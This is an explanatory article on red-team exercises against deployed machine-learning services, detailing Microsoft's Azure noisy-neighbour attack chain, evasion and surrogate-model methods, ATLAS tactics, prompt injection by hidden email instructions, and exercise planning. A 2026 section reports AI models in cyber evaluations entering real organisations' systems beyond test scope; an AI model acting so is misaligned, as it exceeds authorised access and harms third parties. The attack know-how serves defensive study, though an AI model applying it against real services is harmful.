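# Red-team exercises against deployed machine-learning services

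## What is a red-team exercise against a deployed machine-learning service?

A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find out what a real attacker could do to them. Security teams have long run such exercises against ordinary computer networks, and some companies now run them against deployed machine-learning services. A deployed service is a trained model in use, together with the data pipeline, the storage, the interface and the rules that act on the model's output. In an early case that Microsoft published in 2020, the company's red team set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, its cloud platform.

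The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines a *red team* as a group of people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". According to the entry, the exercise aims to demonstrate the impact of a successful attack and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team. If the red team gets in and nobody on the blue team notices, the exercise has found a gap in monitoring as well as a way in.

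### How it differs from other tests

A red-team exercise is most similar to a penetration test, but it also covers the organisation's policies, processes and defences. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended security controls, describes a penetration test as starting from the vulnerabilities testers can identify and then demonstrating how an adversary could use them. The US federal control for red-team exercises, which myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises* reproduces, allows for social engineering (deceiving staff) as well as technical attacks, and requires the team to follow rules of engagement agreed beforehand. FedRAMP's *CA-8(2) requires Red Team exercises* obliges cloud companies that sell to the US government to run or commission such exercises and to supply a written test plan and a report.

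A robustness benchmark is much narrower than a red-team exercise. The researcher takes a fixed set of test inputs, alters each one within a stated limit, and reports the share that the model still classifies correctly. Often the researcher also assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, explain that the main reason for this assumption is to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Such a benchmark assumes knowledge that a red team has to obtain, so its score doesn't measure whether an outsider could get the model file.

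"Red teaming" also has a second, probably more familiar meaning, in which testers type prompts into a chatbot to make it produce harmful text that its developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues class this as misuse, because the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model. The testers need only the chat window, with no special account or knowledge of the machines behind it. The two kinds of red teaming overlap when a chatbot can read company documents or operate other software, because a prompt can then expose data or set off an action elsewhere. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, has begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios fall within this overlap and cover prompt injection (planting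 instructions in the text a model reads) against organisations' chatbots.

### One request through the service

A company's spam filter makes a good example, because most readers have met one from the outside. A message arrives at the mail gateway, the server that accepts mail from the internet. Feature code then turns the message into numbers, in this case a count of how often each word on a list occurs. The model multiplies each count by a weight fixed during training and adds up the results:

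score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the count of word i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 3, "free" 2 and "claim" 1. A message with one of each scores 6. A decision rule compares that score with a threshold, say 4, and the mail server acts on the comparison by putting the message in quarantine. (The numbers are invented, and real filters use many more features and usually more complicated models.)

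The model is only one stage of the service, and an attacker may have more success targeting another. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks that Microsoft and MITRE released in 2020, describes an example. Researchers at Skylight studied a malware detector made by Cylance and found a second model that, when it rated a file as safe, overrode the first. They attached attributes of known good files to malware, and the override let it through.

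A decision rule can also make an attack harder. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector (phishing pages are fake sites that collect passwords) that sends inputs to human analysts whenever its models are uncertain. An attacker whose page only makes the models uncertain still has to fool an analyst.

The files behind the service sit outside the path of the message:

- The model file, here a list of weights, usually lies in cloud storage or in a model registry, which is a store for successive versions. The serving machine loads a copy from there.
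- The training data, here old messages with the labels "spam" and "not spam", lie in a database or storage bucket that both the data scientists and the retraining job can read.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and service identities with which people and programs prove who they are. They belong in a dedicated secrets store, though developers also leave them in configuration files and code.
- Logs of requests, scores and logins go to a monitoring system, if somebody has set one up. According to the *Case Studies Page*, production ML systems have little or no logging attached to their use.

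Model artefacts are the files that make up or describe a model, including its weights, configuration, feature code and training data. In practice, access to one place on this list can give access to others. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, protected its source-code repository with a password, but a misconfiguration allowed anyone to register an account. According to the *Case Studies Page*, an outside researcher found production credentials in the repository, along with copies of the company's applications and keys to storage buckets holding 70,000 video samples. The matrix lists this method of entry as a "valid account", meaning that the attacker uses a genuine login and doesn't need to exploit a software flaw.

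### Evasion, and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives the output they want. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Suppose the spam filter gives "agenda" and "minutes" a weight of −1.5 each because those words appear mostly in legitimate office mail. A spammer who adds both to the message above lowers its score from 6 to 3, which is below the threshold, so the filter delivers it. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations of evasion attacks on this additive type of spam filter to 2004.

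Mathematically, the attacker's problem is usually to find the smallest change δ to an input x for which f(x + δ) equals the chosen output, where f is the model. With photographs, a small δ keeps people from noticing the change. With spam, the size of the change matters less than whether the message still makes sense, because it must still sell something to whoever opens it. Attackers don't have to solve the problem mathematically. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the phishing detector had marked uncertain, and the attackers had made them just by cropping, masking or blurring images.

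The difficulty of evasion depends a good deal on what the attacker knows. White-box access means full knowledge of the model. A spammer with the weights file, for example, can see which words lower the score and by how much. Black-box access means seeing only outputs. A spammer might send test messages to a mailbox behind the same filter to see which arrive. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the word list but not the weights. Black-box attacks are slower, especially if the service returns a verdict without a score, because each attempt then yields less information. Vassilev and colleagues nevertheless report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Several hundred near-identical messages would still stand out to anyone reading the logs.

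The spammer can avoid much of that traffic with a surrogate model, a substitute trained to behave like the target. The spammer uses white-box access to the surrogate to find adversarial examples, then sends them to the real filter. Examples that also fool the real filter are said to transfer. Will Pearce and Nick Landers did this to Proofpoint's email protection system. They collected the scores that the system wrote into email headers and trained a copycat model on them. They then used the copy to find samples it scored favourably, and applied what they had learned to write malicious emails that got past the live product.

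Offline evasion means preparing adversarial examples on a copy or a surrogate, away from the live service, and online evasion means submitting them to the live service. These terms describe where the attempts take place, whereas white-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows. The spammer with the stolen weights and the spammer with a surrogate both work offline with white-box access to a model, but the surrogate is not the model they are trying to evade. Offline attempts don't appear in the defenders' request logs, though the earlier work of building a surrogate may. Pearce and Landers, for example, had to gather scores from the real system first. Some published methods train a group of surrogates without querying the target at all.

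### Goals and techniques: ATT&CK and ATLAS

When machine learning came along, security analysts already had a common way of describing intrusions, MITRE's ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) calls it a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as Initial Access, a first foothold in the system. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as phishing or using a valid account. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, covers attacks on corporate systems with 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

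ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, has the same layout and covers AI. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training firm's guide, lists 16 tactics, of which 14 come from ATT&CK. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which ranges from querying an interface to holding the weights, and AI Attack Staging, which means preparing an attack on the model. The surrogate attack on the spam filter fits these tactics quite easily. Reading up on the vendor's product is Reconnaissance, obtaining scores is AI Model Access, training the surrogate and working out the messages is AI Attack Staging, and the delivered spam is Impact. At each step, a defender can ask what would have stopped the spammer, or at least left a trace.

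The ATLAS tactic Defense Evasion can be confused with an evasion attack on a model, but it is broader and means avoiding detection by security controls in general. According to the April release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK has split its own Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

### From the Threat Matrix to ATLAS

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. In its announcement, Microsoft said the matrix was primarily for security analysts because the company considered securing ML systems an information-security problem. The matrix copied ATT&CK's layout so that analysts, many of whom saw attacks on ML as a future concern, would not have to learn a new framework.

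Experience also supported the choice of audience. Microsoft had found that attackers combine ordinary techniques, like phishing and moving from machine to machine inside a network, with techniques aimed at the model, and that stealing a model tends to be a step towards evading it. The Clearview case supports the choice rather strongly, since it involved no adversarial machine learning and an expert on robust models would have had nothing to contribute.

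Vassilev and colleagues drew a different boundary for NIST, covering attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaving attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That division is sensible for a vocabulary, but an exercise that starts with a login and ends with a misled model falls on both sides of it. A draft successor, which NIST (2026) released for comment on 9 November, concentrates on agentic AI systems, which take actions through software tools.

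MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021. Counts from early release notes headed *July 2022* (2022), MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and CyberDefenders show that it has grown a good deal since.

| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data 2.0.1 (notes headed July 2022) | 16 | 47 | 13 |
| Data 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 112 | 33 |
| 2026.05 (27 May 2026) | 16 | about 170 | 57 |

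EC-Council, a certification body, gives the same totals as the last row and also lists 35 mitigations. These figures go out of date quickly because MITRE moved to monthly releases in spring 2026. Much of the recent growth concerns language models and agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that a single project between MITRE and its industry partners produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

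The number of case studies in ATLAS doesn't measure how often criminals attack AI systems. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as based on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups, although CyberDefenders calls the case studies real attacks on real systems. Since September 2025, ATLAS has labelled each technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research setting. The middle label, "demonstrated", covers techniques that have succeeded in a red-team exercise, and "realized" means that a threat actor has used the technique in a real incident.

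## What did Microsoft's red team do to an internal Azure service?

Microsoft's red team used an ordinary login to reach the files behind a machine-learning model in Azure, worked out offline which inputs would mislead the model, and replayed those inputs against the live service. The company's account, on the *Case Studies Page*, is a few sentences long and doesn't name the service. Hyrum Anderson, the machine-learning specialist on the exercise, has since given more detail in a conference talk, a podcast and a set of slides. His account differs from the written record on whether the team ever had the model itself.

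### The service and its weak point

Anderson spoke about the exercise in February 2021 at Enigma, a security conference. The abstract of Anderson's *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021) mentions only an engagement on Microsoft systems that rely on machine learning. According to Dark Reading's news report on the talk, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021), the target was a web portal where users request computing resources, along with an internal model that assigned each request to a physical machine. Users requested virtual machines or containers, which are two ways of running several users' software on one computer. The report refers readers to a Microsoft GitHub page for more about the attack, so the exercise Anderson described is almost certainly the one in the written record.

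In *AI Insecurity*, the slides from a later talk, Anderson (2023) calls the model "hidden" because its input is private and internal and users never see its output directly. He doesn't name the product there either.

The service's weak point was that it could put too much work on one machine. Cloud operators often promise more capacity than a machine has, because most users need only part of what they ask for. Suppose a machine has 32 processor cores and hosts 16 virtual machines. Each may use up to eight cores, but the operator expects it to use two, so the expected demand is 16 × 2 = 32 cores, which just fits. If an attacker owns four of the sixteen and runs them flat out, those four alone take 4 × 8 = 32 cores, and the other twelve still want 24. (The numbers are invented, and none of the published accounts explains how the real model chose a machine.)

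An attacker who knows which requests lead to this kind of crowding can cause it on purpose. Engineers call a user who slows down everyone else on the machine a "noisy neighbour". According to Anderson's slides, the threat the exercise was meant to test was noisy-neighbour denial of service.

### From the login to the replay

ATLAS lists the exercise as case study AML.CS0010. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS data, divides the exercise into eight steps, starting with reconnaissance to gather information about the target model. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), an episode of Microsoft's podcast Security Unlocked, Anderson describes himself as "going for a ride with the Azure red team". He told the security specialists what a machine-learning model would probably look like, and two of them, whom he calls Kathy and Susie, found it. He then worked on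 breaking the model, and they completed the operation.

The team's second step was to enter the network with a valid account. According to Dark Reading, the team had credentials from the start, on the assumption that a real attacker could get some by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. Anderson's slides put phishing first in the attack chain, but this is probably the route he expected an attacker to take, not something the team did. The exercise therefore didn't measure how hard it would have been to get that first login.

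Using the account, the team found the model file and the training data it needed. The slides describe the storage for data and code as "overprivileged", meaning that accounts had more access to it than their work required. Dark Reading reports that anyone could view the training data and key parts of the system's data collection, though they could not change the training data. Read-only access still allows copying. In the fourth step, the team took the model and data out "via traditional means", and ATLAS gives no further detail on the method.

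In the fifth step, the team searched offline for adversarial examples. These were resource requests that would make the model choose a placement that oversubscribed a physical machine. At Enigma, Anderson said a practical reason for working offline was that the team didn't know what logging or monitoring Microsoft had attached to the live model.

Next, the team reached the target model through an exposed API, an interface through which programs send requests. If the model was hidden from users, the team may have reached it by asking for virtual machines, since MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) counts using a product that relies on a model as access to that model. The team would then have had to infer the model's answers from how the service behaved. In the seventh step, the team submitted the adversarial examples and checked that they worked on the production system. In the eighth, it replayed them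 and, according to the ATLAS record, accomplished its goals.

In Anderson's more concrete account of the ending, the team logged in through a different account and requested resources in the combination it had worked out offline. Virtual machines with heavy processor and memory use would then starve the other containers on the same host. His slides describe this as an integrity violation (the model gives a wrong answer) that leads to an availability violation (other users lose the service).

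It is less clear how far the team took this on the live system. Anderson is quoted only on what the team "could then" do, and according to Dark Reading's opening summary, the team found the overload by testing its own offline version. According to the ATLAS record, the attack succeeded in production, but the record includes nothing about what stopped working or for whom. The team may have confirmed that its requests worked on the live service, then stopped before starving anyone's containers of resources.

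### The model file or a rebuilt copy?

According to both the 2020 text and ATLAS, the team found the model file. ATLAS also classes the offline work as white-box optimisation on the target model. But Anderson said at Enigma that the team had built a "poor man's" version that was probably not identical to the production model, which would make it a surrogate.

The slides support the talk's account more than the written record's. What they call "model theft" is building a local copy of the model, and their diagram shows data storage and training code as the sources. Someone with the data and the code can rerun the training and get a model that behaves much like the original. The two models will usually differ slightly, because training involves chance and the owner may have since retrained the original.

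Anderson's version is more likely to be right, because he did the work on the model himself and described it in much the same way in 2021 and 2023. Whoever wrote the 2020 text may have used "model file" loosely, perhaps for the code that defines and trains the model. The team may also have found a file and rebuilt the model anyway, but then it would be strange for Anderson to stress how rough the copy was.

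How much the exercise proves depends on whether the team had the real model file or rebuilt the model. If it had the real file, an example that worked offline should also have worked live, provided the service prepared its inputs the same way. If it rebuilt the model, the examples had to transfer to the live service, and the seventh step was the first real evidence that they did. The repair would also differ, because locking away the model file wouldn't have stopped a team that could train its own model from data anyone could read.

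### How the written record changed

The 2020 text has four steps, and ATLAS has eight. Two of the four added steps come from splitting steps in the older text, which combines the valid account with the discovery of the files, and the API with the replay. The other two, the removal of the files and the test on the production system, are new information.

The split probably came with a change of format. By October 2021, ATLAS had imported several of the techniques in its case studies from ATT&CK. It was also using the steps of the case studies as examples on each technique's page, according to MITRE (2021), and a step can't easily describe two techniques when it serves as an example of one.

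The closing summary also changed. In 2020 it gave two examples of ordinary intrusion techniques: finding a valid account and executing code through an API. The later version keeps the first example but replaces the second with exfiltrating data. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats this version. It better describes an attack that depended on copying files, although nobody has published a source for the correction. The older page lists "None" under "Source".

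Credit for the exercise has changed more than once. MITRE's *Included Microsoft*, an early edit to the matrix's GitHub page, replaced two team names on the "Reported by" line with "Microsoft". The summary above that line still credited the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team. By March 2023, AVID was crediting the Microsoft AI Red Team instead.

These credits probably refer to the same people. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative* (2025), a paper on Microsoft's later exercises, says the AI Red Team was officially founded in 2018, before this exercise. Anderson, however, remembers a much less formal arrangement. He told Security Unlocked in June 2021 that he had joined about a year and a half earlier, and that on the machine-learning side "I was the red team". Foresight Institute's short biography, *Hyrum Anderson*, credits him with organising Microsoft's AI Red Team and overseeing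 its first exercises on production systems. Microsoft may have credited an early exercise to the team that later did such work full time.

If he joined around the end of 2019, as he recalls, and the matrix came out in October 2020, the exercise took place in the roughly ten months between. By the time of the podcast, the team had a specialist, Will Pearce, who could run a whole engagement alone. Pearce was one of the two researchers who had copied Proofpoint's email filter.

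### What Microsoft hasn't published

None of these accounts gives the type of model, the success rate, the number of adversarial examples, the number of queries to the live service or the length of the exercise, so we can't tell how much effort the attack took or how conspicuous it was. An attack that needs three thousand unusual requests for virtual machines should be much easier to detect than one that needs three.

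There is no public record of whether anyone at Azure noticed the login, the copying of the files or the test requests, and Microsoft has not described what it repaired. Anderson's general advice was to protect both the data and the model and to add sanity checks, such as making sure that a model isn't over-provisioning resources. Such a check would help against this attack no matter how the attacker found the requests, because it applies to the placement rather than the input. It is not publicly known whether Azure added one.

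### Two other exercises from the same period

The Azure Red Team also attacked a new Microsoft product for running AI at the "edge", on devices near where the data is produced rather than in a distant data centre. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the team sent queries to a publicly available version of the product's model and studied the responses. It then built an automated system that kept altering an image, in ways people couldn't see, until the model misclassified it. When the team gave the altered image to the product, it made a misclassification too.

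PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* divides this exercise into five steps, none of which was a break-in. The only ordinary security technique the team used was reconnaissance. Tighter permissions on Microsoft's storage would have made no difference, because the team started with a model that was already public. The published accounts don't make clear whether the product ran that model unchanged or a version Microsoft had adapted, so it is hard to know how impressive the final step was.

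An early version of the matrix's page also described a Bosch exercise on an internal edge system. The Bosch team wanted to extract the model and evade it, and reconstructed the system from what it extracted. The later *Case Studies Page* omits this entry and lists only Microsoft's edge exercise.

MITRE's AI red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, in 2020 according to PromptRiskDB. Like the Azure team, it had a valid account, but the account gave it much more limited access. The team could use the service and its API, and it used the account to identify the list of IDs that the model could recognise. It couldn't access the model itself, so it trained a surrogate on open-source data.

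The list was useful because the team wanted a targeted misclassification, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance. The team used the surrogate to design a visual pattern that would work as a physical patch in front of a camera. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* names the method as expectation over transformation, which optimises the pattern for its average effect over many variations, such as changes in angle and lighting, so that it doesn't depend on one perfect photograph. The team then sent images containing the patch through the API, and the service returned the wrong identity the team had chosen.

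| Exercise | Access | Offline work | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure service | Valid account, with readable training data and either the model file or enough to rebuild the model | Search for resource requests that would lead to an oversubscribed machine | Replay met the team's goals; the extent of any disruption is unpublished |
| Microsoft, Edge AI product | Public version of the model | Automated changes to an image, too small for people to notice | Product misclassified the image |
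| MITRE, face-identification service | Valid account, with the list of IDs and an API | Surrogate trained on open-source data; physical patch designed on it | Targeted misclassification |

If Anderson is right about the rebuilt model, there is no firm evidence that any of the three teams worked offline on the exact model it later attacked. The Azure team would still have had the closest substitute in one respect, because it trained its copy on the service's own data. MITRE's team had only open-source data and still got the result it wanted. But the records of both exercises omit the same details, including how many patches failed before one worked, so comparing them can't establish how much easier the stolen data made the attack.

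## How are the target, the starting access and the limits of an exercise chosen?

The organisers of an exercise usually start with an outcome the product's owners badly want to prevent, then work out who might cause it and how. They also decide how much access the red team gets at the start and what it must leave alone. Interpreting the result requires taking these choices into account. The Azure team, for example, had a login from the start.

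### Assume breach

"Assume breach" is the premise that an attacker will eventually get in or already has. Microsoft describes it as a mindset that guides its spending and design decisions. The company treats every application, service, identity and network, including its own, as insecure and already compromised. The practice was already many years old when Microsoft published *Red Teaming* (2014), a blog post about its cloud security. According to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, it started with tabletop exercises, in which staff from across the business talked through possible attacks. Microsoft then set a red team against a blue team on real systems.

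Those red teams attack live production systems without warning the engineers or the operations staff. After each breach, the two sides tell each other everything they did and saw.

People who plan exercises also use the phrase more narrowly, to mean giving the red team a foothold at the start. One reason to do this is that phishing is likely to work on someone in a large company. Suppose a company has 500 employees, and each has a 1% chance of giving away a password in a phishing campaign. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one employee does so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Starting with a foothold might save the red team, say, three weeks of phishing, which it can spend looking for the model.

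The probability is much lower when the attacker needs a particular kind of account. In an invented example, if only five people can read the training data and the campaign has a 1% chance of catching each of them, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Giving the red team an ordinary employee's login is therefore reasonable, but giving it a data scientist's login assumes away most of the difficulty.

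The chance that an attacker succeeds can be written as a product:

P(success) = P(login) × P(success given a login)

A team that starts with credentials tests only the second factor. The blue team also loses its earliest chances to detect the intrusion, such as a colleague reporting the phishing email or a login from an unfamiliar country. It may therefore miss an intruder it would have caught during the initial break-in.

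Giving the red team credentials also affects how long it takes. Microsoft says it measures its red team first on how long it takes to compromise an asset and then on how long it takes to reach full compromise, which could mean control of the administrator account for a whole network. If a team starts with a login, its times aren't comparable with those of a team that had to break in.

Employees tend to collect permissions as they change roles, while an account created for the exercise may have very few. A team using the new account could fail where an attacker with a real employee's account would succeed, so the organisers would do better to copy the permissions of a long-serving employee.

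Organisers can also vary the starting access. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose exercises in which outside specialists try to sabotage an AI model or plant hidden behaviour in it during development. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time. Later rounds would remove these advantages. The organisers could then find the minimum defences the blue team needs to detect and block the attack, which they can't learn from a single exercise. The drawback is the cost of running the exercise several times.

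### From a worst outcome to an objective

Anderson told Security Unlocked that his team asked a product's owners for their nightmare scenario, because the owners knew it best, and then tried to make it happen. Afterwards, the team explained how it had done so and recommended fixes.

Microsoft's AI red team later followed much the same order on a larger scale, conducting more than 80 operations by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with the possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The team narrows the search by asking what the system can do and where people use it. A small language model that can't read base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters, isn't worth attacking with instructions hidden that way. A model that summarises patient records deserves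 more attention than the same model used to help write a story.

However, owners can be wrong about what an attacker wants. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, reviewed a brief from a client that seems to have been worried about its chief executive's email. Mandiant thought state-backed hackers were more likely to want the client's research and government connections. It also advised the client to assume that an attacker using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, would get in. The client's worst fear was a useful starting point, but someone who knew the likely attackers had to check it.

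Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each attack under five headings, which they call an ontology. The table shows their own example, an assistant that summarises emails, and applies the same headings to the Azure exercise.

| Heading | Email assistant | Azure exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System: the model or application under test | Assistant that reads and summarises a user's emails | Request portal and the model behind it |
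| Actor: the person the team imitates | A scammer | Someone with an employee's login |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages, methods and exact steps of the attack | An email containing hidden instructions to the assistant | Valid account, offline search, replay |
| Weakness: what makes the attack possible | The model struggles to tell its developer's instructions from text in an email | Overly broad access to data and code |
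| Impact: the harm that follows | The user clicks a malicious link and loses data or installs malware | Other users' containers run short of resources |

Besides hostile actors, Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, including people in distress who turn to a chatbot. Distinguishing a weakness from its impact is useful because one weakness can lead to several harms and may need more than one repair. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

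The ontology has no heading for what the defenders noticed, so if the exercise is meant to test them, the organisers need to record that separately.

An impact such as "other users run short of resources" is also too vague to test. Suppose the owners of a cloud service are most afraid of noisy neighbours. A written plan might look like this (the details are invented):

- **Objective:** From an ordinary account, get the live service to place four of the team's virtual machines on the same physical machine.
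- **Success criterion:** The team manages this in at least three of ten attempts with prepared requests, and in none of ten with ordinary requests.
- **Permitted accounts:** Two named accounts with the permissions of a typical developer. The team may not use any other credentials it finds, but must report them.
- **Forbidden data:** Other users' files and the contents of their requests.
- **Stop condition:** The team stops an attempt once the four virtual machines share a host, and never runs them at full load. It stops the whole exercise if another user's work slows down.
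- **Contact:** A manager on the defending side who knows about the exercise, can be reached at any hour and doesn't tell the analysts on duty.

The ten ordinary requests are there to rule out luck. A real service may fill one machine before it starts on the next, in which case ordinary requests would often land together, and without the comparison the team could claim credit for the way the service normally works. If the service instead chose at random among 100 machines, the chance of all four landing together would be (1/100)³, or one in a million, and even one success would be striking.

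The stop condition leaves the last step unproven, because the team never observes a neighbour slowing down. The team could test that step separately on a machine reserved for the exercise, using its own virtual machines as the neighbours.

An exercise needs the contact because the defenders are supposed to treat the attack as real. Microsoft's blue team has to respond to a red-team breach as it would to any other, which includes planning how to contain or evict the intruder. If that plan involves taking a busy service offline, the contact has to be able to tell them it's an exercise.

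### Limits on a live service

Microsoft's rules of engagement bar its red team from targeting customers' data, applications or tenants (a tenant is one customer's separate area of the cloud). According to the account of the team's race against the clock, the team also never interrupts a service. If the Azure exercise followed this rule, that would explain why the published accounts are so vague about the damage.

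A company that runs its model on another company's cloud also has to follow that provider's rules. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement* prohibits customers from doing any denial-of-service testing, accessing data that isn't wholly their own or running automated tests that generate a lot of traffic. Another version of the rules forbids testing Microsoft's own assets. An Azure customer therefore couldn't have run the noisy-neighbour exercise. Customers would suffer from the attack, but they depend on Microsoft to test for that kind of flaw.

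Exercises usually ban the red team from reading customer data, which causes a problem with machine learning because the training data are often customer data. A spam filter, for example, learns from people's mail. If the red team isn't allowed to open that mail, it can't train a copy of the filter on it, and the exercise may miss the easiest attack. One solution is for the team to show that its account could open the files, without reading them, and then continue with an artificial dataset of the same form. This protects the customers, but an attack based on artificial mail will probably work less well than one based on real mail.

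*AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues at Google, states that "Everything is in scope". In context, this seems to mean that an attacker can choose any route into the system, whether or not it involves the model. The planning stage in the slides still includes setting rules and deciding in advance which teams will do the repairs.

Organisers also have to choose between attacking the live system and attacking a copy. Microsoft generally attacks production, which tests the real permissions and the people watching the alarms. Banerjee and Aarne would keep their model attacks on separate test equipment, because interfering with an actual training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars of computing. However, they aren't sure a test system is realistic enough.

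The choice should depend mostly on whether the team can undo what it does. Fooling a live spam filter once delivers one bad message, preferably to the team's own mailbox. But if the filter learns from the messages it receives, that message could also affect later decisions, so the team should either use a copy of the filter or keep its messages out of the training data.

### Who does the work

Brunner and colleagues divide the work at Google into classic red teaming, ML red teaming and adversarial testing. Classic red teaming deals with infrastructure and the software supply chain. An ML red team adds machine-learning expertise and carries out a full scenario based on a particular attacker, such as a crime group trying to get around an automated abuse filter. Adversarial testing consists of individual attacks, typically attempts to make a model break a specific safety policy.

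The mix of teams and tests depends on the target. For ML APIs, the slides suggest that a classic red team may be enough. During model development, the classic team attacks the infrastructure and supply chain, the ML red team takes part in research to anticipate threats, and testers try individual attacks on the model. A product with machine learning built in gets all of these.

The advice about APIs seems too optimistic if the concern is that the model will give wrong answers. MITRE's exercise on the face-identification API needed people who could train a surrogate model and design an adversarial patch. A traditional red team might have found the list of people the system could recognise but not known how to use it.

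The Azure exercise paired Anderson with infrastructure specialists. Few people can do both jobs, as Will Pearce later did.

Banerjee and Aarne propose splitting the work between US intelligence agencies and specialist firms. Teams from the agencies would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems. The firms would separately attack the models, assuming various levels of access. The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies. The government would classify the results but share anonymised lessons with participating companies.

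The split makes recruitment easier, but it leaves the handover between the teams untested. If the Azure team did have to rebuild the model, a separate ML team that assumed it had the original would have tested an easier attack. The infrastructure team might also have failed to recognise useful files. Running the infrastructure exercise first, and giving the ML team only what the first team had reached, would solve part of this problem.

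*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for merging AI and cyber red teams. AI testers would gain formal rules of engagement and more experience imitating realistic attackers. Cyber teams would have to get used to flaws in AI systems that engineers often can't patch. Anderson similarly said on Security Unlocked that AI shouldn't have its own security department. A mixed team seems better for testing a service already in use, because the attack may depend on someone recognising what a file is for. Splitting the work makes more sense for attacks on training, which would need separate equipment anyway.

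### Test boundaries that failed in 2026

Boundaries also failed in related tests, in which an AI model plays the attacker so that its developer can measure its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google disclosed that Gemini had done the same to three others, and that Meta disclosed a similar incident. All the incidents were linked to Irregular, an outside testing company. In Anthropic's case, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

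Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under the rules in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, testers must now cut the test environment off from the internet and check this before every evaluation. They must also make sure the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look elsewhere. Every prompt must state what is in scope, and a monitor must alert a human and end the run if the model goes outside that scope. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope and stop conditions with outside testers. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but a month later it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Its pre-release checks now include a deliberately misconfigured test with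 no permitted solution.

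## How does a red team find the model and learn what it does?

A red team can learn about a model from what the organisation has published, from files on its internal systems, and from what the service returns. The team wants to know what the model predicts, what kind of model it is, which features of an input it uses, whether it returns scores, and how often its owner retrains it. The Azure exercise started with reconnaissance, but Microsoft hasn't said what the team read or asked.

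The table matches these sources to technique names in the July 2026 version of MITRE's ATLAS.

| Where the team looks | What it can learn | ATLAS techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Public material | Task, likely architecture, sometimes the input features and update schedule | Search Open Technical Databases; Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis; Search Victim-Owned Websites; Search Application Repositories |
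| Internal files | Exact architecture and features, possible outputs, retraining schedule | Discover AI Artifacts; Cloud Service Discovery; Process Discovery |
| The service's outputs | Scores, possible outputs, type of model, signs of an update | Discover AI Model Outputs; Discover AI Model Ontology; Discover AI Model Family |

ATLAS puts the public searches under the tactic Reconnaissance. PromptRiskDB lists the three output techniques under Discovery, which MITRE describes as something attackers do after they get in. That listing is a little misleading, because an ordinary customer can study a service's outputs without breaking in.

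### Public material

Companies publish a lot about their models. MITRE points out that they often train an open-source architecture on their own data, so an attacker who learns the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate. A red team can look in papers by the company's researchers and in technical blogs, which tend to have more practical detail, such as the software the company uses and how customers reach the model.

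Public material is sometimes enough to rebuild a model. According to the *Case Studies Page*, two researchers used public documentation about GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, to gather similar training data. They released their own version before OpenAI released the largest one. A group at Berkeley used published papers, rather than guesswork, to choose data and architectures similar to those behind Google Translate and two other translation services.

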